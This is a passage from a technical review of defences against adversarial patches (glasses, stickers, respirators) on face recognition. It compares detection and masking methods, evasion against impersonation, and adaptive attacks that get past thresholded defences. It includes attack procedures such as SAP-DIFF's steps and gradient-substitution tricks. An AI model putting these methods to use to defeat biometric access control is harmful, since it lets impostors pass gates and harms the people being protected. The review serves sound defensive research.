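| Random blobs | 5.51% | 14.19% | 22.40% | 55.32% |
| Respirator | 0.00% | 0.02% | 13.35% | 61.95% |

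LGS did better on glasses than SAC, which scored 30.76% even with a recogniser better prepared for covered faces. Ignoring the patch's outline therefore helps with glasses, the thin shape that SAC's squares handle worst. But LGS was 30 points behind SAC on stickers and 66 points behind on respirators.

LGS and JPEG do not learn from example patches, but their scores still differ by 40 points or more between shapes in the table. Some shapes are simply harder to defend against, so a large gap between two shapes is not enough to show that a defence has failed to generalise from its training.

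### Does area or texture explain the order?

Texture is unlikely to explain the results in this table. The same attack algorithm made every pattern, with the same step size and cap, so the noise should look similar in all five regions.

The order of LGS's scores across patch shapes depends partly on how much of the face the patch affects. Stickers, rectangles and glasses rank in the same order under LGS as they do when the true patch region is covered. The respirator is an exception. Covering it leaves almost as many faces recognisable as covering glasses does, but LGS scores 34 points lower on the respirator than on glasses, so whatever survives the smoothing must do more harm with the respirator.

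The respirator's area is the most likely cause. A large solid patch gives the attacker more pixels, and their combined effect can stay strong even after LGS weakens each one. But RADAP does not state the area of any test accessory, and a respirator also differs from glasses in position and outline. The gap also depends on the recogniser. It was much smaller with EfficientNet-B0, which, defended by LGS, identified 48.23% of faces with respirators and 59.82% with glasses. Trimming the respirator to the area of the glasses, without moving it, would test whether area is the cause.

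Texture has a large effect when the shape stays the same and the attack algorithm changes. This table gives the accuracy of LGS on MobileFaceNet.

| Patch region | Projected gradient descent | Auto-PGD | TAP | RSTAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 60.75% | 79.70% | 47.72% | 57.22% |
| Random rectangles | 54.90% | 74.86% | 43.22% | 50.77% |
| Glasses | 47.26% | 71.46% | 45.84% | 48.96% |
| Random blobs | 22.40% | 42.29% | 15.88% | 20.47% |
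| Respirator | 13.35% | 52.34% | 1.88% | 5.14% |

All three alternatives were weaker than projected gradient descent against DOA, so Auto-PGD's poor results against LGS may just mean that it is a weaker attack. TAP, however, was more effective against LGS than projected gradient descent for all five regions. It also cut JPEG's accuracy on glasses from 29.96% to 6.99%. TAP's search probably favours coarser patterns that survive smoothing and compression.

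On the respirator, LGS's accuracy varied by up to 39 points depending on the attack algorithm, while the accuracy of RADAP's segmenter, which was trained on patches, barely changed. LGS and JPEG also lose much of their accuracy when the attacker optimises against the defence as well as the recogniser.

### Looking for dense detail

Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for areas with unusually varied pixel values. It measures this by entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels near a given point that have value *k*, the entropy there is

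$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A window of 64 identical pixels has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 64 different values has 6 bits. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a detector for multiple patches, sets out Jedi's procedure:

1. Compute the entropy around every pixel to make a map of the image.
2. Choose a threshold for this image with the help of statistics from clean images, and erase everything below it.
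3. Pass what remains through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and keep the output above a second threshold.
4. Fill in the marked area and run the recogniser on the repaired image.

In the version that *SpaNN* describes, a change in the recogniser's answer after the repair also triggers an alarm.

The entropy measure is not tuned to any particular outline, but the autoencoder may be, because it learned from examples what a marked patch should look like. A sticker with large areas of flat colour could also have less entropy than a beard.

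Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that Jedi's success depended heavily on the attack. They tested it on ImageNet photographs against two attacks, AdvP and LaVAN, which both place an optimised pattern at a random position. With the Inception-V3 classifier, Jedi kept 67.6% of answers correct under AdvP but only 20.3% under LaVAN. With Swin-S, the figures were 89.1% and 12.1%. They suspect this is because Jedi's autoencoder was trained on one style of patch.

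Patch size matters too. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, an extended version of the same work, reports that Jedi's accuracy against AdvP patches was 67.6% when the patch filled 5% of the image, 42.2% at 10% and 33.8% at 15%. A larger patch also hides more of the object, so the fall may reflect this as well as a weaker defence.

### Locating and repainting the patch with a diffusion model

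Kang and colleagues' defence, DIFFender, uses a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to produce realistic pictures by removing noise, often guided by a text prompt. When they added a moderate amount of noise to an attacked photograph and let the model remove it, most of the picture came back intact but the patch did not. Two cleaned-up versions of the same photograph also differed most inside the patch.

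DIFFender turns that disagreement into a map of the patch:

1. Add noise at a ratio of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.7 or more, the model loses the overall structure of the picture.
2. Remove the noise twice in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. Repeat this and average the differences over three pairs.
3. Mark the pixels where the average difference is above a threshold, then smooth and slightly widen the marked area.
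4. Let the same model repaint that area over many steps, guided by a prompt such as "clean".

If $a^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the two results in pair *k*, and there are *m* pairs, the initial map is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big|a^{(k)}_{ij}-b^{(k)}_{ij}\big|>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The full method replaces the words of both prompts with adjustable numbers and tunes them on only eight images from one attack. The tuning rewards an accurate map, a repaired image close to the original, and similar features inside the classifier.

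Kang and colleagues suggest that a patch stands out because its pattern is more complex than anything in natural photographs, or because it is a meaningful picture where it does not belong. The second reason may give DIFFender an advantage over LGS and Jedi, since a smooth cartoon on a forehead is out of place even though it has no noise.

Repainting the patched area raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points compared with blanking it out on ImageNet with Inception-V3, but it could be risky on a face. A repainted dog's ear only has to look like a dog's ear, whereas repainted eyes may look convincing without matching anyone the system is meant to recognise. The risk should be greatest with glasses and respirators, which cover features that cannot be fully predicted from the rest of the face.

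### DIFFender's test on faces

Kang and colleagues tested the defences with FaceNet on LFW against GDPA, which uses generated patterns, and RHDE, which uses ordinary stickers. The earlier tests of SAC used the same two attacks.

| Defence | Clean faces | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| LGS | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| SAC | 100.0% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
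| Jedi | 100.0% | 74.2% | 43.9% |
| DIFFender, empty prompts | 100.0% | 79.3% | 57.2% |
| DIFFender, tuned prompts | 100.0% | 81.1% | 60.7% |

The undefended recogniser scores 100% on clean faces because the test kept only photographs it got right. The figures are consistent with a sample of 512 photographs, the size Kang and colleagues give for their robustness tests, so each has a sampling error of about four points either way. DIFFender's lead over SAC under GDPA is therefore too small to rely on.

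The defences differed more clearly against RHDE, where SAC and Jedi did no better than no defence, within sampling error, while DIFFender gained 18 points. DIFFender made most of that gain with empty prompts, before any tuning on patches, so that part cannot come from familiarity with a particular shape. The tuned version still misidentified almost 40% of the faces.

It is unclear whether this was a closed-set test. Kang and colleagues call the recogniser a classifier and report accuracy, which suggests a fixed list of people. But FaceNet usually compares features by distance, and LFW is a standard dataset for such comparisons. Neither version of the paper gives the number of people, the rule for a correct match or the attacker's goal on faces. The score counts correct identifications, so it measures protection against evasion whatever the attacker's goal.

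The patch shapes are also unspecified. The extended version describes RHDE's patches in general as irregular and natural-looking. Neither version reports a score for glasses or a respirator. The gap between the two attacks on LFW is therefore best read as evidence about texture and placement.

Surprisingly, LGS identified 71.9% of faces under GDPA but only 60.9% of clean ones. On 512 photographs, that is 56 more correct answers with a patch than without, far too many to be chance, and neither version of the paper explains it. The patch may have drawn the smoothing away from the face. If LGS measures each gradient relative to the steepest ones in the same image, a noisy patch would make the edges of the eyes and mouth relatively shallow, so the filter would smooth them less than on a clean face, where they are the steepest. Differences in settings or in the choice of photographs could also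 be responsible. Putting a harmless but noisy sticker on clean faces would test the first idea, since LGS should then identify more faces with the sticker than without it.

The settings are suspect because JPEG compression lowered FaceNet's score on clean faces by 56 points here, but lowered MobileFaceNet's by less than one point in RADAP. Stronger compression or a more fragile recogniser could explain the difference, and either would make JPEG a poor baseline for judging DIFFender.

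A test outside face recognition bears more directly on shape. The extended version adapts DIFFender to thermal cameras and tests it against an attack that optimises the shape and location of patches instead of a complex pattern. With the pedestrian detector YOLOv3, the adapted defence reduced the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 14.8%, but the detector then missed 7% of pedestrians with no patch. The tuning used eight attacked images from a single attack, which the paper does not name, so these shapes may not have been new to the defence.

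Attackers can also use diffusion models. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) combines patches for evading face recognition with forensic detection. A defence built on a diffusion model may be less able to detect patches designed with a similar model. Testing DIFFender on such patches would show whether this happens.

### Detectors that only flag the image

A system can also reject a suspicious photograph without locating the patch. Wang and colleagues describe AmI, a method for faces that finds the neurons in a recogniser that respond to visible features such as the eyes and nose. It strengthens those neurons, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the modified network names a different person from the original. AmI needs no examples of attacks, so no patch shape is built into it. Glasses might still be difficult for AmI, because they alter the features it relies on.

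Another method in the survey, by Peng and colleagues, compares local features of the suspicious face with those of a reference photograph. This suits a gate where the visitor claims an identity, but it is less useful for finding a wanted person in a crowd, because there is no claimed identity to determine which reference to use. The survey gives no results by patch shape for either method.

Kumar and Agarwal published the most direct recent test of detectors on unseen patches in April 2026, but its ten patches were designed to fool three ImageNet classifiers, not face recognisers. Of the detectors trained on a single patch, the most accurate on the other nine combined Vision Transformer features with a simple linear classifier. It averaged 79.9% accuracy on unseen patches in COCO images and 76.9% in ImageNet images, compared with about 99% for the best detector on familiar patches. Guessing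 would score 50% if clean and patched images were equally common.

The choice of training patch considerably affected the detector's score, so a designer with only one example of an attack relies partly on luck. On COCO, the same detector scored 73% after training on one patch and 86% after training on another. Random alterations to the training images, including Cutout, changed the result for the best training patch by no more than two points.

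Kumar and Agarwal also added natural image noise, of the sort a poor camera might produce, which was absent from the detectors' training data. The detectors' accuracy on unseen patches fell by another five or six points. The noise hurt the classifiers under attack far more. ResNet-18 correctly identified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images, 29.8% with a patch, and between 1.6% and 3.4% with a patch and noise. There is no figure for noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the last drop comes from combining noise with a patch. The patches differ mainly in style, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a detector trained on stickers would detect adversarial glasses.

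*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) avoids training by searching a database of known patches. It turns parts of an image into lists of numbers, retrieves similar entries, and uses a vision-language model to judge the image. The paper argues that irregular shapes remain detectable because the search relies on similarity instead of geometry. But the database already contains square, round, triangular and realistic patches, so detecting those shapes doesn't show that the method works on unseen ones. A fair test would remove every patch of one shape from the database and then attack with that shape.

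### Looking at the face more than once

All the defences discussed so far use a single photograph. *Embodied Active Defense* collects further views of the face and combines them before giving an answer. One part of the system chooses the next viewpoint, and another updates a representation of the scene after each view. A patch of any shape then has to mislead the recogniser from several angles, and the extra views may reveal features that the patch hid in the first.

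Wu and colleagues trained this system without adversarial examples. They compared it with SAC and PatchZero, a defence that blanks out the patch, and reported higher accuracy on clean and attacked faces. To keep the comparison fair, they first trained SAC and PatchZero on patches of random noise. Their system still did better when those two defences were trained on adversarial patches.

The comparison used impersonation patches of several sizes and attacks of different lengths. It therefore tests a change in patch area, which LGS and Jedi handled badly, but not a change from stickers to glasses or a respirator. The approach also needs a camera that can move or a person willing to turn, which is reasonable at an entry gate but impossible with a single stored photograph.

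## Does protection against evasion carry over to impersonation?

In closed-set recognition, a defence that stops every evasion also stops every impersonation with the same patches, because the recogniser gives each photograph only one name. The measured results mostly agree. In RADAP's tests, six defences identified at least as many faces under impersonation as under evasion, apart from one difference of 0.07 percentage points. But those scores do not measure how often attackers passed for their chosen person, and neither FACESEC nor RADAP reports that figure for a defended recogniser.

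### Why evasion is the easier goal

Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of all images an attacker may make from photograph *x*, given the patch region and the cap on colour change. Let $N(x')$ be the name the system returns for image $x'$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any target $y_t$ other than the wearer *y*,

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}[N(x')=y_t]\ \le\ \max_{y'\neq y}\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}[N(x')=y']\ =\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}[N(x')\neq y]$$

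The left side is 1 if the best impersonation succeeds, and the right side is 1 if the best evasion succeeds. The middle expression links the two, because evasion in a closed set of 100 people amounts to impersonating whichever of the other 99 is easiest. The best impersonation rate over many photographs therefore cannot exceed the best evasion rate.

A good score under impersonation is no evidence of protection against evasion, because a recogniser that never mistakes person 12 for person 13 might still mistake person 12 for person 40.

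The inequality also requires the same set of permitted images on both sides. A defence that withstands evasion with rectangular patches may still fail against impersonation with glasses, because the patch shape has changed as well as the goal.

This order does not hold in open-set systems, because an altered face can match the stored photographs of both its wearer and the target. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, optimised eyeglass patterns on one recogniser, CosFace, and tested them on another, ArcFace. One of their algorithms achieved evasion in 0.25% of the photograph pairs and impersonation in 45.5%. ArcFace would presumably still have matched many of those impersonators to their own photographs.

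### When measured rates break the order

The inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but it may not hold for the attacks tried in an experiment. In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of an undefended VGGFace recogniser. Impersonation with faint noise over the whole image succeeded on 100% of the photographs, compared with 94% for evasion. With stickers, the rates were 100% and 98%.

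These figures mean that the evasion attack missed patterns that work. If both tests used the same 100 photographs, as the set-up suggests, then for at least six faces the impersonation attack found whole-image noise that worked and the evasion attack did not. Sampling error can't explain this, because even one such face proves that the evasion search was incomplete.

One possible cause is the loss function. Let $z_k$ be the recogniser's raw score for person *k* and $p_k$ the probability it becomes. The gradients of the two cross-entropy losses are

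$$\frac{\partial \ell(y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y],\qquad \frac{\partial \ell(y_t)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y_t]$$

If the network assigns the wearer a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every entry in the first gradient is close to 0. The second gradient has an entry near 1 for the wearer and one near −1 for the target, so the impersonator has a clear direction from the first step. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each value, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack until rounding errors distort it. Tong and colleagues do not investigate the cause, and the evasion search may instead have stopped at a mediocre pattern.

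A tester can correct for this by counting a face as protected from evasion only if neither attack changed the name the model gave it. By that count, the undefended VGGFace had no protection against stickers.

### The two goals on undefended recognisers

Tong and colleagues ran both attacks on all five closed-set recognisers. The table shows the success rates for an attacker with full knowledge, listing evasion before impersonation.

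| Recogniser | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99% / 95% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| FaceNet | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| ArcFace18 | 100% / 89% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 77% |
| ArcFace50 | 99% / 67% | 94% / 58% | 99% / 60% |
| ArcFace101 | 98% / 58% | 95% / 50% | 99% / 73% |

The attacker's goal made little difference on VGGFace and FaceNet, but on ArcFace101 only half of the sticker wearers were recognised as their targets, while 95% avoided being recognised as themselves. A closed-set recogniser always matches a face to someone on its list, so those 95% were all recognised as someone else, and the attackers' difficulty was in controlling who that was.

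No accessory is consistently best for impersonation. The face mask was the weakest of the three on ArcFace18 and the strongest on ArcFace101. Each rate is based on only 100 photographs, so the 15-point gap between masks and glasses on ArcFace101 could partly be due to chance, but the 23-point gap between masks and stickers is harder to attribute to chance.

The gap between evasion and impersonation is much wider when the attacker has to work on a substitute network. When the attacker knew neither the recogniser's design nor its training data, face masks achieved evasion in 26% to 30% of cases and impersonation in 0% to 1%. When the attacker knew FaceNet's design but not its training data, glasses achieved 90% evasion and 28% impersonation. Attacks developed on a substitute network apparently carry over to another network better when they only have to hide the attacker's identity than when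 they have to imitate a particular person.

The impersonation attacks in FACESEC fit a separate pattern to each photograph. Tong and colleagues say that creating an effective universal impersonation attack, which uses one pattern for many photographs, is an open problem. An attacker at a real camera faces a similar difficulty, because one printed pattern has to work while his head moves.

### Defences under impersonation

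FACESEC tested DOA, the defence that trains on adversarial rectangles, only against evasion. The comparison of evasion and impersonation on defended recognisers comes from RADAP, where Liu and colleagues tested every defence against both. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, first under evasion and then under impersonation.

| Defence | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
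|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 3.15 / 29.21 | 24.58 / 63.73 | 1.20 / 16.35 | 30.77 / 50.15 | 12.47 / 22.59 |
| JPEG | 29.96 / 57.00 | 32.44 / 56.74 | 0.02 / 11.43 | 39.90 / 52.15 | 14.19 / 24.39 |
| LGS | 47.26 / 68.04 | 60.75 / 77.74 | 13.35 / 43.72 | 54.90 / 72.24 | 22.40 / 39.44 |
| PatchCleanser | 5.18 / 30.69 | 63.21 / 68.10 | 0.44 / 20.55 | 49.30 / 63.52 | 12.10 / 17.85 |
| SAC | 30.76 / 61.99 | 90.66 / 90.82 | 79.24 / 80.14 | 88.98 / 89.53 | 21.83 / 30.50 |
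| RADAP | 91.39 / 91.42 | 92.55 / 92.55 | 87.46 / 87.46 | 92.11 / 92.23 | 78.86 / 78.79 |
| RADAP with grid filling | 84.72 / 84.89 | 91.28 / 91.28 | 83.55 / 84.23 | 89.97 / 90.24 | 69.79 / 70.56 |

Of the 35 pairs, 31 have a higher score under impersonation than under evasion, and three have the same score. The remaining pair, RADAP on random blobs, is 0.07 points lower under impersonation, a difference of about five photographs out of roughly 7,000. The largest increase is for DOA on stickers, from 24.58% to 63.73%. A designer who tested DOA only against impersonation with stickers would think it worked on most faces, although evasion defeats it on about three quarters of them.

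RADAP's scores are almost equal because it covers the patch. If the defence marks the patch region *M* exactly and sets those pixels to zero, the recogniser receives

$$(x+M\odot\delta)\odot(1-M)=x\odot(1-M)$$

The pattern *δ* no longer appears on the right side, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker designed it for evasion or impersonation. The scores for glasses fit this closely, since the true-region ceiling is 91.42%.

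The segmenter was trained only on evasion patterns, and the equation does not explain why it also found the impersonation patches. The noise probably looked much the same, because only the attack's goal differed from training. RADAP's result is good evidence that changing the goal alone does not hide gradient noise from the segmenter, but it does not cover an impersonator who uses another kind of pattern.

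SAC also covers patches, but on glasses its accuracy was 31 points higher under impersonation than under evasion. On the same photographs, this means the goal changed the outcome for at least 31% of the faces. SAC's accuracy on glasses also varied with the attack algorithm. Both differences probably arose because part of the pattern stayed visible or because different squares passed.

DOA, JPEG and LGS leave the patch in the photograph, so the attacker's goal can still affect the result. Evasion succeeds when any of 99 wrong names scores higher than the right one. Impersonation has to raise the score of one particular name, and if it doesn't raise it enough, the wearer's own name may still score highest. Accuracy should therefore be higher under impersonation than under evasion, even with a defence that does nothing specifically to stop impersonation.

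Liu and colleagues report no impersonation score for an undefended recogniser, so RADAP's results don't show how much DOA helps against impersonation. Under evasion with glasses, the undefended MobileFaceNet scored 0%, so all of DOA's 3.15% is an improvement. Under impersonation, DOA scored 29.21%, which would be a large improvement if the undefended score were 5%, but slightly worse than no defence if it were 30%.

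### What robust accuracy leaves out

An impersonation attempt can end in three ways. The recogniser may name the wearer, the target or some third person. If *A* is robust accuracy, *T* the target success rate and *O* the share of photographs given a third person's name, then

$$A+T+O=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 0\le T\le 1-A$$

Liu and colleagues report only *A*. For DOA against impersonation with glasses, *A* is 29.21%, so the recogniser misidentified 70.79% of the photographs. If all of those errors gave the target's name, the attacker would pass for the target about 71% of the time. If they were spread evenly over the other 99 people, he would do so about 0.7% of the time. The first case would be much more serious at an entry gate that gives different people different permissions.

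The true figure for DOA is probably well above 0.7%, because the attack aims at the target. In FACESEC, attackers with full knowledge impersonated the target in at least half of cases on undefended recognisers. However, they could use the full range of colours, while RADAP's attackers had to stay within 0.3 of the original. Such a tight limit may hinder impersonation more than evasion. *IAP*, the 2025 paper on patches that people cannot see, says it is difficult to reach a chosen label with limited changes.

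The same calculation puts an upper limit on target success for the other defences. Under impersonation with glasses, the limit is 69.31% for PatchCleanser, 43.00% for JPEG, 38.01% for SAC and 31.96% for LGS. The true rates could be anywhere from zero to these limits, so the table cannot rank the defences by how well they stop impersonation. For example, SAC might lead to more errors than LGS but let fewer attackers through, if it hides so much of the face that most of the wrong names are not the target's.

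Only RADAP's upper limits on impersonation are low enough to be useful. It misidentifies 8.58% of attackers with glasses, so at most that share can have passed for their targets. Most of these errors are unlikely to be successful impersonations, since RADAP also misidentifies 6.00% of clean faces, and covering part of the face accounts for nearly all the rest. If the errors were spread evenly across the other 99 people, about 0.1% of attackers would be identified as their targets by chance.

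FACESEC has the opposite gap. It reports a target success rate of 50% for stickers on ArcFace101, but not whether the other half of the wearers were identified as themselves or as a third person. Both research groups could fill these gaps without running another attack if they saved the names their recognisers returned.

### Easy and hard targets

The success rate of impersonation also depends on who the targets are, as it did with the printed glasses of 2016. In FACESEC, each person on a list tries to impersonate the next, and the last tries to impersonate the first. Everyone is an attacker once and a target once, so no unusually easy face can dominate the average. But this covers only 100 of the 9,900 possible pairs, and a security designer may want to know the worst case rather than the average.

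An attacker who can choose his victim will do better than that average. Suppose ten of the 100 people may enter a laboratory. Someone without permission only has to be recognised as one of the ten, so his best success rate lies between the rate for a fixed target and the evasion rate. If all the other 99 people had permission, it would equal the evasion rate, because being mistaken for any of them would get him in. In FACESEC's measurements for stickers on ArcFace101, the fixed-target rate is 50% and the evasion rate is 95%.

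It is hard to predict which people will be easy to impersonate. Xiao and colleagues printed glasses for one volunteer to impersonate three randomly drawn people, then compared 100 video frames of him with each target. They had optimised the patterns on ArcFace and tested them on two other recognisers, CosFace and FaceNet. With their main method, CosFace gave average similarities of 27.2, 21.4 and 12.0 to the three targets, on a scale where identical features score 100. FaceNet gave 22.8, 24.6 and 33.4. The third person was the hardest target for CosFace and the easiest for FaceNet.

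The experiment used only one attacker, and the paper does not report his similarity to the targets without the glasses. Some of the variation may come from how closely his face already matched each target on each network. Even so, targets that are hard to impersonate on one recogniser may not be hard on another.

Liu and colleagues do not state how they chose the targets in RADAP. The choice matters little for the RADAP defence, because a fully covered pattern cannot make the face match any target. For DOA, JPEG and LGS, choosing targets differently could change the scores by an unknown amount. Testing all 9,900 attacker-target pairs in a set of 100 people would show how much the choice matters for that set. With one photograph per person and FACESEC's 200 steps per attack, this would take about two million gradient computations for each recogniser and patch shape.

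### Patterns that only an impersonator would use

An impersonator can copy the target's features, whereas an evading attacker has no particular face to imitate, so his optimiser usually produces noise. Xiao and colleagues tried the simplest form of copying, pasting the matching part of the target's photograph into the eyeglass region without optimisation. In an open-set test on CelebA-HQ, ArcFace accepted the attacker as the target in 47.25% of pairs.

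The same paper introduced TAP, one of the attack algorithms in RADAP's tests, and a second attack called GenAP. GenAP searches among the outputs of a network that generates faces, so its patches look like eyes and eyebrows. When Xiao and colleagues optimised patches on ArcFace and tested them on CosFace, impersonation succeeded 36.75% of the time with standard TAP and 58.25% with GenAP. Starting TAP from the target's face instead of the attacker's raised its success rate to 49.75%. A weak starting point can therefore make a recogniser seem safer than it is, at least when the attacker optimises patches on a substitute model.

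A newer attack takes the idea further. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, build the patch inside a diffusion model and refine it by querying the recogniser, whose weights they do not need:

1. Convert photographs of the attacker and the target into the diffusion model's internal representation, and blend the two.
2. Disrupt the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which features it draws on, so that it stops reproducing the attacker's own face.
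3. Move the blend in the direction that leads from the attacker's features to the target's.
4. Turn the result into a picture, fit it to the attacker's face as a mask, and query the recogniser for its features.
5. Adjust the blend to bring those features closer to the target's, and repeat from step 2.

The paper reports an average improvement of 45.66% in attack success over the best earlier method on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with about 40% fewer queries. But the attacker needs a recogniser that returns its features, which a locked entry gate would not normally do.

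Such patches could be a serious problem for a segmenter trained on noise. If RADAP marks the patch, it removes the borrowed features with the rest of the region, but if it mistakes them for ordinary skin and eyes, the recogniser receives the whole pattern. There seems to be no published score for RADAP, SAC or DOA against GenAP or SAP-DIFF, so RADAP's near-equal scores for evasion and impersonation apply only to patterns of gradient noise.

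Switching targets is also becoming easier. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) presents a network that takes a picture of the attacker and one of the target and produces a patch in a single pass, without retraining for each target. The same network handles evasion. The paper tests it on the face datasets PubFig and CelebA-HQ. An attacker with such a tool could generate a patch for every person on the list and wear the most promising one, so an average over fixed targets is a less useful guide to the risk.

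Few tests since 2025 have measured defences against impersonation. The 2024 version of *Embodied Active Defense*, which gathers several views of a face, used impersonation patches in its comparison with SAC. Yang and colleagues, who extended that system in 2025, define a deceptive patch as one that makes the prediction wrong. In a closed set, this definition includes every successful impersonation, so training against all deceptive patches would protect against both goals. In practice a system trains on a sample of them, which may include none that look like another person's eyes. Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success across a range of tasks, but that figure combines face recognition with object classification and driving, so readers can't tell from it how much of the protection applies to impersonation.

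A tester could directly test RADAP against impersonation without designing a new attack. They could paste each target's eye region into the eyeglass frame, run the existing segmenter, and count how often the recogniser returns the wearer's identity, the target's or a third person's. Running the same photographs without the segmenter would show how many impersonations the segmenter had stopped.

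## Do the results hold when the attacker knows the defence?

An adaptive attack optimises the pattern against the recogniser and its defence together. When Liu, Shen and colleagues ran such an attack on RADAP without its grid-filling step, accuracy fell from 91.39% to 16.45% on glasses and from 87.46% to 4.61% on respirators. With the step, accuracy was 82.85% on glasses and 81.81% on respirators. These two figures may be too high, because the attack may not have targeted the grid-filling step.

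A defence can seem to generalise across patch shapes simply because the attacker did not optimise against it. An attacker who optimises against the recogniser alone has no reason to hide the noise in the pattern, so the same noise appears in glasses, stickers and respirators. A segmenter that detects this noise will do well on every shape. If the attacker also optimises against the segmenter, the noise can change in every shape, and the segmenter can lose its high scores on all of them.

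### Obfuscated gradients

Suppose a segmenter gives a pixel a 0.9 probability of belonging to a patch, and the defence covers every pixel above 0.5. If a small colour change lowers the probability to 0.89, the defence still covers the pixel and the recogniser's output stays the same. The attacker's gradient is therefore zero, although a larger change could expose the pixel.

To see this in the mathematics, take a grey image with one number per pixel. Let $P_{ij}$ be the segmenter's probability for a pixel of the attacked image $x'$, and let *h* be the threshold, which is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below. The recogniser receives the covered image $u_{ij}=x'_{ij}(1-h(P_{ij}))$, and the gradient of its loss is

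$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{ij}}=\big(1-h(P_{ij})\big)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_{ij}}-\sum_{k,l}x'_{kl}\,h'(P_{kl})\,\frac{\partial P_{kl}}{\partial x'_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_{kl}}$$

The first term is the pixel's direct effect on the recogniser, which is zero if the defence covers the pixel. The sum is the pixel's effect on what the defence covers, which is also zero because the slope $h'$ is zero on both sides of the threshold. When both are zero, projected gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

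*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradients like this obfuscated. A hard threshold, randomness in the defence and very deep chains of computation can each make gradients useless to an attacker.

For thresholds, they run the defence as it is when computing its output, but replace the threshold with a smooth function when computing the gradient. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so $h'$ is no longer zero. For a defence that changes the image only slightly, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged. For a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

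An attacker should use the smooth function only to calculate gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, their attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. They were in effect optimising against a different system from the one in use.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

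An attack may be too weak to test a defence if it does worse than an attack that uses less information, or if it succeeds less often when allowed to make larger changes. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, but their absence does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not identify every case of obfuscation.

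### How the grid-filling step works

RADAP's grid-filling step, which Liu, Shen and colleagues call "split and fill", changes the map of marked pixels before the defence covers anything. It divides the 112 by 112 photograph into 8 by 8 cells, each 14 by 14 pixels. If the segmenter marked more than 14 of a cell's 196 pixels, the defence covers the whole cell. Otherwise it removes the marks and leaves the cell uncovered. If $\hat M$ is the map of marked pixels, the rule for each cell is

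$$\text{cover the cell if}\quad \sum_{(i,j)\in\text{cell}}\hat M_{ij}>14$$

To expose a cell that lies entirely within a patch, the attacker has to make the segmenter miss at least 182 of the cell's 196 pixels, or 93%. A thin patch is easier to hide. A strip of eyeglass frame 4 pixels wide covers 56 pixels of a cell it crosses, and the attacker has to make the segmenter miss 42 of them, or 75%.

The step also covers more of the face. With edges 4 pixels thick, the 80 by 30 pixel frame from the earlier example fills 6.5% of the photograph, but it can trigger 18 cells, which cover 28%. SAC's squares could cover 71% for the same frame, so the grid hides much less, but it still hides skin and eyes that the segmenter correctly marked as clean.

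This extra cover lowers accuracy against attackers who ignore the defence, from 91.39% to 84.72% on glasses and from 78.86% to 69.79% on random blobs. The loss is smaller for more compact patches, at 1.27 percentage points for stickers, 2.14 for random rectangles and 3.91 for respirators. Accuracy on clean faces does not fall.

How much grid filling lowers the score also depends on how the recogniser was trained. On glasses, it lowers the score by almost 16 points for an ordinarily trained recogniser, but by only 3.5 for one trained with Cutout's rectangles. With grid filling, the Cutout recogniser scores 85.14%, slightly better than the one trained on blobs. This is probably because the filled area consists of square blocks, which look more like Cutout's rectangles than like blobs.

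Liu, Shen and colleagues found that using too few cells covers too much of the face, while using too many leaves parts of the patch visible. They chose 8 by 8 cells as a compromise for their experiments and suggest that other uses may need a different number.

### Accuracy under the adaptive attack

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first against the ordinary attack and then against the adaptive one. Both attacks use projected gradient descent for evasion, and the recogniser is a MobileFaceNet.

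| Defence | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 29.96 / 1.33 | 32.44 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 39.90 / 21.48 | 14.19 / 7.29 |
| LGS | 47.26 / 18.09 | 60.75 / 25.11 | 13.35 / 0.00 | 54.90 / 28.47 | 22.40 / 9.53 |
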